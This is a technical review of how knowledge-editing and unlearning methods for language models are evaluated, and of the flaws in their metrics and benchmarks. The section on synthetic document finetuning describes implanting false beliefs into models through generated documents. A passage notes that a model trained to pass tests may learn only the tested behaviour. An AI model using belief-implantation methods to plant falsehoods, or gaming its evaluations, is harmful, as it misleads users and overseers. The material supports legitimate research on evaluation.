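Suppose a model rejects 70 of 100 target statements before the edit and accepts 30. After the edit, it accepts 28 of the 70 it had rejected and 20 of the 30 it had accepted. That is 48% of all the statements and 40% of those it used to reject. The published rule gives 28/80, or 35%, which is lower than both. The distortion is small if the model accepted few of these false statements before the edit, as one would hope, but the paper doesn't report how many it accepted.

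A fairer test would also present the statement with the old answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) shows that a model updated by further fine-tuning can write the new answer while calling both the old and the new one correct. Such a model would pass a test that contained only the new statement. Testing both statements can distinguish a model that accepts only the new answer from one that accepts both. A tester can also add plainly false statements to check whether the model accepts almost anything.

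### Mentioning the old answer first

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, tested whether added context brings the old answer back. In their example, an edit changes the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and the edited model completes "The President of the United States is" correctly. When the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before the same sentence, the model answers Biden again. The added context was either a question like this one, the old answer repeated several times, or a summary of the old answer's Wikipedia page in at most three sentences.

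OM is the share of cases in which the model's reply matches the old answer, and OP is the share in which the old answer is more probable than the target. OP should be at least as high as OM, because it also counts cases in which a third answer is more probable than both. The table gives OM and then OP, in per cent, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on cases from CounterFact. Without the added text, every method scored at least 94.9% on the usual comparison between target and old answer.

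| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49 / 52 | 31 / 36 | 29 / 31 |
| MEND | 35 / 40 | 34 / 38 | 34 / 38 |
| ROME | 55 / 58 | 62 / 64 | 38 / 38 |
| r-ROME | 55 / 57 | 64 / 68 | 40 / 40 |
| MEMIT | 53 / 55 | 40 / 42 | 37 / 37 |
| PMET | 70 / 72 | 67 / 72 | 39 / 42 |
| AlphaEdit | 73 / 74 | 68 / 72 | 35 / 36 |

Xie and colleagues built the test set by editing the model with ROME, MEMIT and MEND and keeping only the prompts on which the old answer returned after at least one of the three. The table therefore gives shares of these prompts, not of all edits, and the old answer may return far less often after an edit picked at random. Still, the selection does not explain why AlphaEdit and PMET did worse than ROME on the Wikipedia summaries, since neither was used to choose the prompts.

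All three kinds of text name or describe the old answer. Language models tend to reuse words from the prompt, so the model may be copying the old answer from there instead of retrieving it from its weights. A tester could check this by adding the same kind of text about a third answer, which the model never gave for that fact. If the reply switched to the third answer as often as it switched to the old one, the test would be measuring suggestibility. Xie and colleagues report no such control.

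In a model edited with ROME, switching off certain attention heads in the later layers lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% on prompts with the added text, and raised the target's from 16% to 21%. These heads clearly help to bring the old answer back, but they might only be carrying it over from the added text.

The source of an outdated answer makes little difference to someone using the model. People often mention an outdated answer in their questions, and a model that repeats it misinforms them. The source matters only for the claim that the old fact survived the edit.

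### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* has the edited model choose between its original answer and the edit target, without arguing for either. For the question of which fictional universe Superman belongs to, the options are "New Gods" (the original answer) and "DC Universe" (the target). The model replies with a letter, and one version of the test adds an option to say it is uncertain. The paper uses 1,000 zsRE questions and compares the model's choices with three older scores.

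| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Exact match, teacher forcing | Exact match, free generation | Accepted by a judge model | Chooses the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% | 37.3% |

RLEdit raised exact matches in free generation by 54 percentage points, but raised the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model chose the target by only 8. After its edits, the target was on average thousands of times as probable as the old answer when the model completed the question directly. That preference mostly disappeared when the model had to pick a letter. AlphaEdit did about as well on multiple choice as in free generation, so not every method that changes weights fails this test.

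The paper's text states that RLEdit and UltraEdit chose the target less often than the unedited model, but its table shows them choosing it slightly more often. The paper is also unclear about whether these figures include the "uncertain" option and inconsistent about which questions they cover. These problems probably don't explain the large difference between AlphaEdit and the other two, but they could account for a difference of 4 or 8 points from the unedited model.

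The order of the options could also affect the results, because the paper's template always lists the old answer as A and the target as B. Swapping them changed the unedited model's choices by only about two points, but the paper does not report this check for edited models. A thousand edits can damage abilities unrelated to the facts, including the ability to answer with the right letter. A model that had lost this ability and favoured A would seem to have kept its old answers.

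The researchers repeated the test with short passages placed before the question. When a passage supported the old answer, AlphaEdit's share of target choices fell from 79.4% to 5.9%, below the unedited model's 14.0%. This drop does not prove that the edit was fragile, because passages also overrode answers learned in training in most cases. A passage supporting the target raised the unedited model's share of target choices from 33.7% to 88.5%.

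An irrelevant passage lowered the share of target choices from 33.7% to 17.6% for the unedited model and from 41.9% to 21.9% for RLEdit. AlphaEdit's share fell only to 69.4%. RLEdit's 8-point gain over the unedited model is weak evidence that the stored fact changed, because unrelated text can move the score by 20 points.

The researchers edited the same 1,000 facts three times, first to the true answer, then to a false one, then back to the true one. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the target answer 79.4% of the time after the first round and 56.8% after the third, although the targets were the same. The researchers attribute the drop to traces of the conflicting edits. General damage from three times as many edits may also have caused it. A control with 2,000 unrelated edits in between could have measured that damage.

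### Asking for consequences of the fact

If an edit changed the stored fact, other answers that depend on it should change too. After an edit changes who the model names as president of the United States, the model should also name a different person as the president's spouse. MQuAKE, a benchmark from 2023, made such questions a standard test. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) describes each question as requiring reasoning along a chain of facts affected by an edit. The benchmark remains in use, and *EngramEdit* takes edits from 3,000 MQuAKE cases, with chains of up to four steps, and tests both direct answers and step-by-step reasoning.

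A model may answer a multi-step question about an edited fact wrongly because the edit is shallow, or because the model is poor at combining facts, including those it learned in training. Suppose a model answers only 60% of two-step questions about unedited facts correctly, even though it knows both parts of each question. If it answers 45% of two-step questions about edited facts correctly, it does three quarters as well with edited facts as with unedited ones. Someone who saw only the 45% would blame the edits for every failure. The control is therefore a set of questions about unedited facts that have the same number of steps, and whose parts the model answers correctly when asked separately.

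Step-by-step reasoning removes some of the difficulty but creates another problem. A model asked for the president's spouse may first write "The President of the United States is", which is exactly the edited prompt. Even a shallow edit will then supply the new name, and the model can work out the rest from the written text. If the model succeeds with written steps and fails without them, the edit could therefore be shallow, or it could be deep but the model can't combine the new fact with others without writing out the steps.

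Moteu Ngoli and colleagues wanted a test that does not require people to write the chains by hand. Their software extracts the people and places named in a question, collects facts about them from a public database, and searches those facts for patterns, such as that married people tend to have the same citizenship. A language model then uses these patterns to write new questions and answers. The researchers edited three sizes of GPT-2 with ROME and with fine-tuning. They also edited the largest with Knowledge Neurons, a method that changes the few neurons most closely linked to a fact.

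The largest reported gap between direct and inferred questions, 24 percentage points, came from fine-tuning the middle-sized model. Its replies had an average word overlap with the right answer of 24.6% on direct questions and 0.45% on inferred ones. But the edits mostly failed even on direct questions, where the best exact-match score was 7.6%, for ROME on the smallest model. If an edit doesn't produce its target, a tester can't use it to learn whether the target's consequences follow.

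A second problem with the rules is that many are tendencies, not laws. In the paper's leading example, an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, and the test expects her husband's nationality to change too. A model that left his nationality unchanged would be reasoning soundly. Other questions have no visible connection to the edit. For example, the software used a question about where Carl Sagan worked to produce one about his occupation, with "author" as the answer.

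After an edit with Knowledge Neurons, the model gave exact answers to none of the direct questions from one dataset, but to 6.5% of the questions that required inference from the edited fact. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues read this as a sign that the method spreads knowledge well. However, a model can hardly infer consequences from an edit that failed. It more likely answered some of these questions from what it already knew, and the unedited model's score on the same questions would have shown whether it did.

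### Training a model on a world where the fact is true

Most of these tests find faults in methods that insert one short sentence. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, examined a more laborious method, synthetic document finetuning. They first write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which a false claim is true. The description also settles consequences that the claim leaves open, such as whether the year would still have the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance. A language model then writes many news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. They fine-tune the model being edited on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, which keep it from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

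They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, and compared the result with two alternatives: AlphaEdit and the most convincing of 20 system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the conversation. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods. They use the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training, and measure it in three ways:

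- Generality is whether the model uses the claim in related work. A model that has learned to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven, and should allow for it when it estimates a bakery's maintenance costs.
- Robustness is whether the claim survives a challenge. The researchers told the model that somebody had just trained it on something false, asked it to find errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
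- Internal representation is whether a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classifies the claim as true and the fact it replaced as false.

AlphaEdit did poorly on all three. System prompts led the model to use the claims in related tasks, but it often abandoned them when challenged. Document training did well on all three for most claims, and longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken them. Obvious falsehoods held up less well, and the model's answer can depend on the task. A model trained on the inverse-cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but marked it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

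The comparison with AlphaEdit is somewhat uneven. AlphaEdit makes single-sentence edits, so the researchers had to split each description into many short claims. Document training also used far more text, and the researchers found that much of its advantage came from the variety of the documents. The results show that deeper changes are possible, but not that AlphaEdit would fail this badly on the single facts it was designed for. A second language model marked the replies, and the reported shares exclude those it could not classify as following one version or the other.

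All 24 claims were false, so the study does not measure how well document training corrects errors. Its results suggest that this training implants a claim more deeply when the claim fits the rest of what the model has learned. True corrections should often fit well, but the training text may also contain plenty of support for a common misconception.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test of the internal representations. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, added 20 facts it already knew, and trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics to classify the one left out. The probe could still pick out most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even where the probe succeeded, the model may not have treated the claim as false, because the synthetic documents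 contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages and the probe may have detected that difference.

Deeper changes can also do more damage elsewhere. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tested how well models tell real things from invented ones. They asked each model whether 24 real and 24 fictional entities were real, then took its average probability of "real" for the real entities minus its average for the fictional ones. A perfect score is 1, and a model that cannot tell them apart scores 0. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of this ability, although their scores on general knowledge, science and mathematics hardly changed. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) found that training on background stories helped a model absorb new knowledge, with the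 milder side effect that the model sometimes applied it where it did not belong. A developer who wants a deep correction therefore has even more reason to count how many other answers it makes wrong.

### Why a passed test does not prove that the old fact is gone

Whether AlphaEdit's edits seem to change the stored fact depends on the test. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Multi-CounterFact, the edited model wrote the target in 95.6% of cases and called the target statement true in 76.5%, the highest share of the nine methods. It also chose the target over the old answer on most zsRE questions. These results suggest that the edits are fairly deep. Yet the model still wrote the target after "is not" in 73.1% of cases, and on Xie and colleagues' selected prompts, a Wikipedia summary brought back the old answer more often with AlphaEdit than with any other method. These figures can't be compared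 directly because the datasets and the numbers of edits differ. They do show that success on the edited prompt predicts little about other prompts, and that passing one test for depth does not guarantee passing another.

Even an edit that passed all these tests might leave the old fact in place. A system prompt changes no weights, so the old fact must still be in the model. Yet in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, system prompts made a model apply false claims to related tasks, and the ordinary probe classified most of those claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Only the challenges and the stricter probe, which could distinguish the prompted falsehoods from true statements, revealed the difference.

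Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model to accept any fact placed in a special field of its prompt. They counted a reply as a success only if it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts it had not been trained on, success rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. They also translated the activations in the middle layers into words. When the field held a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the original model but hardly at all in the trained one. By design, the same weights should still give the original answer when the field is empty.

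In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model directly for using the fact without mentioning its source. Its scores also rose on most of the other tests, but they warn that these scores are harder to trust. The model may have learned the behaviour the tests measure without any deeper change. The same concern would apply to an editing method whose developers tuned it on negated sentences or true-or-false questions.

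*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) provides more direct evidence from models edited with ROME. It uses a mask that disables the same small part of the edited model for every fact. The mask restored the original knowledge for more than 80% of the edits used to find it and for 70% of other edits. Unlike Xie and colleagues' added text, a mask found using other facts cannot supply the old answer, so that answer must have come from the model's weights. The edits had changed the replies but left the information needed for the old ones largely intact.

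## What the right answer is after unlearning

Unlearning, unlike editing, usually has no target answer for a tester to look for. The developer specifies what knowledge the model should lose, but somebody still has to decide how it should reply when a user asks about that knowledge.

Two questions show how much depends on that decision. The first is when the World Health Organization was founded, which the model correctly answered as 1948 before the unlearning. The second is why Marta Lind, an invented private person, lost her job. The model learned the reason from a local newspaper article in its training data, and she has asked the developer to remove it.

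### Four candidates for the right answer

The strictest candidate is whatever a reference model retrained without the forget set would output. This standard follows directly from the aim of unlearning and doesn't require anyone to judge which replies are good. Surprisingly, it can also require an unlearned model to give the true answer some of the time. A reference model that was never trained on the founding year was still trained on text about the United Nations setting up several agencies after the Second World War. It might spread its probability over 1945 to 1950 and give 1948 a probability of 0.20. An unlearned model should then also answer 1948 about a fifth of the time. If it never does, the unlearning has gone too far, and the consistent absence of 1948 can itself reveal the true answer.

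Matching the reference model doesn't guarantee a harmless reply about Marta Lind. A reference model that never read about her might admit that it doesn't know why she was dismissed, but it might also invent a reason. Similarly, in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that image generators never exposed to Van Gogh's style produced a consistent but wrong style of their own when asked for it.

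Reference models are also rare. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that outsiders often cannot get the training data, and that retraining is too expensive even when they can. The forget set may also be hard to define. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, ask what it would mean to forget a former US president when so many training documents mention him. The founding year of a famous organisation raises the same problem, but the single article about Marta Lind is much easier to leave out.

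*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs no reference model. Training on a group of examples leaves a statistical link between the model's activations on them. The test randomly splits part of the forget set in half, measures how strongly the activations on the two halves depend on each other, and checks whether the result is closer to that for known training data or for data the model never saw. The researchers tried it on image classifiers whose training data they knew. Its F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms and is at most 1, ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 depending on the model, the images and the number of examples. The test used 400 to 2,000 examples at a time, so it could not check the removal of one newspaper article.

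A second candidate is a refusal, such as "I don't know". In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty requires a model that has lost some knowledge to say so, and to keep saying so when the user asks again. In one of their examples, a model that had undergone unlearning made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart. A reader who believed the description could be endangered. Refusal also works in Marta Lind's case, provided the model says that it doesn't know, because "I'm not allowed to discuss her dismissal" would confirm that she was dismissed.

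The developer could instead accept a plausible wrong answer, such as 1949. It reads naturally, resembles the guess of an uninformed model and doesn't reveal that anything was removed. Some methods aim for this, such as AltPO, which trains a model towards alternative facts that the model itself has made up. Gu and colleagues object that invented substitutes mislead users more than open uncertainty does. A date that is a year out for the World Health Organization does little harm. But if the model says that Marta Lind stole from her employer, it has replaced a leak with a false accusation. Even a made-up email address may belong to somebody.

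The loosest definition of the right answer after unlearning is any answer except the old one. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines the forgetting goal this way, requiring the model's output to differ from the original answer, though it also requires fluency and relevance. The first requirement alone is easy to check and may be enough if the developer only wants to stop the model from reproducing a copyrighted passage. But a string of nonsense also meets it, and so does "two years before 1950" in place of "1948" if the tester compares wording.

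### Truth ratio and forget quality

Maini and colleagues made the reference model practical to train by using invented facts. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers. A tester fine-tunes a model on all of them and then applies an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors. The reference model is the same starting model, fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

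To compare the two models, they first compute a truth ratio for each question in the forget set:

R = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) / P(reworded true answer)^(1/length)

The average covers five wrong answers worded much like the true one. The exponent corrects for answer length, measured in tokens. The formula uses a reworded true answer because fine-tuning makes the exact training sentence unusually probable.

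Suppose each answer is a two-token year. If the model gives 1948 a probability of 0.64, the adjusted value is √0.64 = 0.80. The table shows adjusted values for an invented model at three stages.

| Model | True year | Average wrong year | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| After mild unlearning | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| After strong unlearning | 0.10 | 0.42 | 4.2 |

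The target is the reference model's ratio, so a higher ratio is not always better. If the reference model's ratio is 0.95, mild unlearning has matched it and strong unlearning has overshot it.

Forget quality makes this comparison across the whole forget set. For each model, let F(r) be the share of questions with a truth ratio of at most r. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the largest gap between the two curves:

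D = max |F_unlearned(r) − F_reference(r)|

Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means the test detected no difference between the models, and a value below 0.05 counts as a failure. Some papers report the base-10 logarithm of forget quality, for which the best value is 0.

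The result depends heavily on the number of questions. A forget set with two authors has 40 questions, which give 40 ratios for each model, and a gap of 0.15 then gives a p-value of roughly 0.8. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the same gap gives a p-value below 0.001. A high forget quality on a small forget set may therefore only mean that the test had too little data to detect a difference, and scores for forget sets of different sizes are not comparable.

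Maini and colleagues tested four basic methods for making a model forget two authors. None reached a forget quality of 0.05, even with twice the usual training. On larger forget sets, some models reached a high forget quality, but by then they were unusable.

Cho and colleagues show that the score also depends on the wording of the true answer. They used gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the old answers less probable, to remove 1% of the TOFU data from a Llama model. The logarithm of forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still wrote, word for word, that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When they used the original answers in the formula instead of the reworded ones, the score fell to −31.05. A score of −5.03 is still a clear failure, since it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, but readers may wrongly take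 the improvement as a sign that the model has forgotten a good part of the material.

Their alternative, FADE, has no fixed answers. For each question, the tester samples 100 answers from each model and measures how much more probable they are under the model that wrote them than under the other one:

FADE = average of log(P_reference / P_unlearned) over the reference model's answers + average of log(P_unlearned / P_reference) over the unlearned model's answers

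FADE gives identical models a score of zero. By this measure, many unlearning methods left the model further from the reference model than it was before unlearning. FADE treats the reference model's behavior as the only standard, so a polite refusal scores badly if the reference model would have guessed.

Papers also use the name "truth ratio" for different formulas. *Replay What Matters* (2026) uses a geometric mean over the wrong answers, which changes the value slightly. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) divides the true answer's probability by the sum of that probability and a wrong answer's probability. With the table's values of 0.80 and 0.20, this version gives 0.80 instead of 0.25, and a higher score means that more knowledge remains.

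### Accuracy near chance and overlap with the old answer

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests for dangerous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so after unlearning a model should score near 25%, as it would by guessing, while its accuracy on general questions should stay the same. On the biology questions, a model that guesses will usually score between about 22.6% and 27.4%.

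Under this goal, the right behaviour is blind guessing, which is stricter than the reference standard. A model that had never read the dangerous texts might still score above 25% by using ordinary biology to rule out some options. WMDP cannot show how far above 25% such a model would score, because the benchmark starts from existing models and has no reference model. A model can also score 25% by always picking the same letter.

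Text overlap is the oldest of these scores and comes closest to the "anything but the old answer" standard. The usual version, ROUGE-L recall, finds the longest sequence of words that the reply and the old answer share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by that of the old answer. The TOFU benchmark uses it alongside other scores. The MUSE benchmark uses ROUGE-L to check whether a model still reproduces passages and facts from news articles and Harry Potter books.

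The ideal overlap with the old answer is above zero, though testers often assume it is zero. Maini and colleagues measured an average overlap of 0.36 for a Llama-2 model that had never seen the fictitious authors. The question supplies the author's name and much of the wording, so even a model that doesn't know the fact repeats part of the old answer.

### Gibberish that counts as forgetting

In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a model, after unlearning by gradient ascent, what one fictitious author's parents did for a living. The model repeated "always". It got a perfect score of 0.00 on the old answer's probability, the overlap and the truth ratio (in a version where lower means more forgetting).

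Adding an automatic fluency score may not help. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and low values usually indicate fluent writing. One reply in Xu and colleagues' study was just the word "at" 128 times in a row. Its perplexity was 1.30, close to the minimum of 1, because after a few repetitions the next "at" is almost certain.

Xu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rate fluency from 1 to 5. They also counted an old answer as forgotten if the new reply lacked most of its key terms or contradicted it. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU. NPO is a gentler relative of gradient ascent, and in these tests both methods also trained the model on the retain set. ReLearn, their own method, fine-tunes the model on vague but relevant answers, for example that fans can reach an author "through conventional electronic communication channels".

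| Method | Overlap with old answers | Forgotten | Fluency | Other authors' facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 3% | 4.88 | 94% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 98.5% | 1.03 | 23% |
| NPO | 0.01 | 95% | 1.25 | 47% |
| ReLearn | 0.28 | 85% | 4.76 | 89% |

Gradient ascent leaves a model whose replies are unreadable and which has lost most of what it should have kept, yet it scores best in the first two columns. Nonsense gets a good "forgotten" score because it contains no key terms, so this score has the same weakness as overlap. ReLearn's overlap of 0.28 looks worse than zero, but it is closer to the 0.36 of the model that had never seen the authors. ReLearn still wasn't a full success, because 15% of its replies didn't count as forgotten.

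### True answers in new words

A model can also lower its overlap with the original answer by rephrasing it. Li, Wang and colleagues asked in which language the fictitious author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes. The original answer was "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience", and after NPO the model replied "She mainly writes in English". By a simple count, only 3 of the original 13 words match ("writes", "in" and "English"), and the paper reports an overlap of 0.20. This is lower than the average for a model never trained on the fictitious authors, even though the reply still gives the correct language.

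The researchers call the cause the "squeezing effect". Probabilities must add up to one, so when training makes one sentence less probable, others become more probable. Suppose a model gives the original sentence a probability of 0.60, rewordings of it 0.20 in total, and all other replies 0.20. Unlearning then lowers the original sentence to 0.02. If everything else grows in proportion, the rewordings rise to 0.49 in total, and the model still states the fact about half the time. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that in practice rewordings gain more than their share, because the model already gave them a high probability.

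They list the truth ratio among the misleading scores in this example, but it was less misleading than the others. Their version is 1 − R, which fell from 0.63 to 0.34, so R rose only to 0.66. An R below 1 means the model still rated the reworded truth above the wrong answers, so a tester who knew the formula would have had reason for doubt.

Overlap can also fail on private data because a nearly correct answer can score low. One of Xu and colleagues' examples asks for a fictitious person's email address, isabella.marquez@futuramail.es. After NPO, the model gave the same address with "futuromail" in place of "futuramail". The overlap was 0.09, because an address counts as very few units and one wrong letter spoils the match. Anyone who received that reply could probably guess the real address.

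### Refusals, and one score for four behaviours

If a model refuses every question, its responses share no facts with the old answers, so its overlap score counts as a success. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) show how much such a score can miss. They trained Qwen2.5 models to unlearn ten famous people, including Karl Marx and Serena Williams, and tested them with RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning real public figures.

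Their training method, GRPO, has the model write several replies to each question. A reward function scores the replies, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The researchers compared four reward functions. The first gave full marks to any reply without words from a forbidden list. The second used the same list but also discouraged refusals. The third had a language model judge whether the reply gave useful information on the broader topic without leaking anything about the person. The fourth rewarded refusal.

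All four reduced the overlap with the old answers on RWKU. In the 3-billion-parameter version, the median reduction was 0.32 for the word list, 0.22 for the list that discouraged refusals and 0.26 for the refusal reward. A second language model then labelled replies to questions the researchers had kept out of training. The figures are medians over the ten people, and one reply can have several labels.

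| Reward (3B model) | Useful on the broader topic | Leaks facts about the person | Refuses or avoids the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forbidden words | 60% | 33% | 73% |
| No forbidden words, refusals discouraged | 95% | 45% | 33% |
| Useful and without leaks | 98% | 2% | 83% |
| Refusal | 7% | 0% | 100% |

On RWKU's overlap score, the model that refused everything did slightly better than the one that leaked in almost half of its replies, and a developer couldn't tell from either score which of the two models they had. The word list led to opposite failures in models of different sizes. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, refused or avoided the topic in 98% of its replies. The largest, with 7 billion, did so in 18% and leaked in 50%.

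The third reward looks best here partly because of how the researchers set up the experiment. They first trained the models on examples of broad answers, since GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that a model already shows sometimes. They also used one training run per person and always took the most probable reply, which can hide leaks that sampling would reveal.

A broad answer is also open to dispute. For the question about the World Health Organization, it might describe how international agencies developed after the war, without including the year or any statement that the year is missing. Balbastre and colleagues give a refusal zero reward under this scheme, whereas Gu and colleagues count refusals as the desired result. In the Marta Lind case, a broad answer about common reasons for dismissal could sound like an insinuation, so "I don't know" seems safer.

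But Gu and colleagues do not accept every refusal. They found that training models to say "I don't know" left much of the knowledge available in multiple-choice questions. When they gave the same training to a model already unlearned with another method, it refused 63% of questions. When they asked again, it refused only 26% both times.

The researchers also added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO chose it very often, which could be mistaken for honesty, but they chose the fifth option about as often when the researchers replaced its text with "I like the weather in California". When the extra option appeared in a random position, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the weather sentence 18%, both close to the 20% expected from guessing. The model had been avoiding the first four letters regardless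 of what the fifth option said.

### Questions that mix forgotten and retained facts

Benchmarks usually test the forget set and the retain set separately, as did 82% of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that Thaker and colleagues reviewed. Users, however, may ask about both in a single question, such as when the World Health Organization was founded and where it has its headquarters. If the model was meant to forget the year, a good reply would leave it out and give Geneva, but a model might refuse both parts or answer both.

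Thaker and colleagues changed popular benchmarks so that questions depended, even loosely, on both the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be kept. Models unlearned with methods that had scored well then either revealed supposedly forgotten information or lost much more of the retained knowledge than the original scores had suggested. The questions were ordinary ones in the benchmark's own language and subject area, not attacks, so the original scores are weak evidence of how the methods perform in normal use.

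Thaker and colleagues also warn that developers can fit a method to the test questions. Some benchmarks define the unwanted knowledge only through those questions, so a filter that recognises them can score well even if it misses every other question about that knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues had cautioned against relying on WMDP alone, but Thaker and colleagues found papers that did.

### Testing the scores themselves

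To find out how reliable the scores are beyond these individual failures, Dorna and colleagues built 60 models, knowing which ones had trained on the true facts. They fine-tuned 30 copies of a small Llama model on data that included facts about 20 TOFU authors, presented as the original answers, rewordings or biographies. The other 30 never saw the true facts. Some of these trained on wrong answers about the same authors and others on biographies of celebrities. Within each group, the researchers varied the learning rate and the length of training.

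They call a score faithful if it is higher for models that have the knowledge than for models that don't, and they used the AUROC to measure how well each score separated the two groups. They also tested robustness on about 400 unlearned models by checking whether a score that indicated forgetting still did so after the weights were compressed or the model was retrained a little. The overall mark is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, so it is low if either one is low.

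| Score | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio (their version) | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the old answer | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE overlap | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Min-K membership test | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength depends on how much of the old answer the tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If it takes the first 3 tokens of a 10-token answer, the score is 0.7. Exact memorisation is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly under teacher forcing, where the tester supplies the correct preceding tokens. Teacher forcing inflates success scores for edits, but it makes unlearning tests stricter because it can expose knowledge that the model would not produce unaided. Membership tests use a model's probabilities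 to try to tell whether a text was in its training data.

The faithfulness test has a gap because none of its 60 models had gone through unlearning. They either had the knowledge or lacked it, and none had been trained in a way that would make them hide it or write gibberish. The robustness test did use unlearned models, but the researchers first excluded any that had lost more than a fifth of their general usefulness, which would remove many that produced nonsense. A model that only writes "always" would presumably have an extraction strength of zero, so even the best score in the table needs a separate fluency check.

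The ranking may not carry over to other models either. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar test of 13 scores on a model that handles both images and text. BLEU, another measure of text overlap, ranked first overall and ROUGE-L second, though ROUGE was among the weaker scores in Dorna and colleagues' test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison was the most faithful. Fill-in-the-blank and classification questions gave stable scores but did little to distinguish models with the knowledge from models without it.

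Dorna and colleagues also compared eight unlearning methods, and the ranking depended on the standard they used. One score combined forgetting, general usefulness and closeness to the reference model on membership tests. On that score, GradDiff, which uses gradient ascent alongside ordinary training on the retain set, came last with 0.009 out of 1. When the score left out closeness to the reference model, GradDiff came first with 0.87.

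The second ranking is flawed because it rewards as much forgetting as possible, which places GradDiff far above the reference model, which had never seen the forgotten authors. The reference model's forgetting score was only 0.31, against GradDiff's 0.97, because an uninformed model still gives true answers some probability. With a usefulness score of 0.99, its harmonic mean under the second rule would be 0.47. This ranking makes sense only for a developer who wants the old answer gone whatever the side effects, not for one who promised to make the model behave as though it had never read the data.

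## What it means to remove knowledge rather than suppress it

A model can give the same outputs as a retrained reference model and still store the knowledge that its developer wanted to remove. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained models to imitate one that had never been trained on the unwanted information, which is about the best that training on outputs could achieve. A few steps of fine-tuning still reversed the unlearning. A developer who promises to have removed the knowledge therefore needs a standard that applies to the weights.

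### A definition based on the weights

In October 2024, Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* proposed a standard for removing knowledge, using the founding year of the World Health Organization as an example. In a world where the right year was 1949 and the training texts said so, a model would store 1949, so its weights would differ from those of the real model. If the developer applied the same unlearning method in both worlds and it removed the knowledge, the resulting weights would not differ in any way that depends on the right year. They could still differ by chance, because training is partly random.

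Knowledge is suppressed if the weights still depend on the right year but the model doesn't give it under ordinary questioning. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives an example from a very small network in which training had switched off one output. The network still computed a useful score for that output, but the score stayed below the threshold for showing it. Resetting one number partly exposed the score again. The paper doesn't claim that unlearning in language models works the same way.

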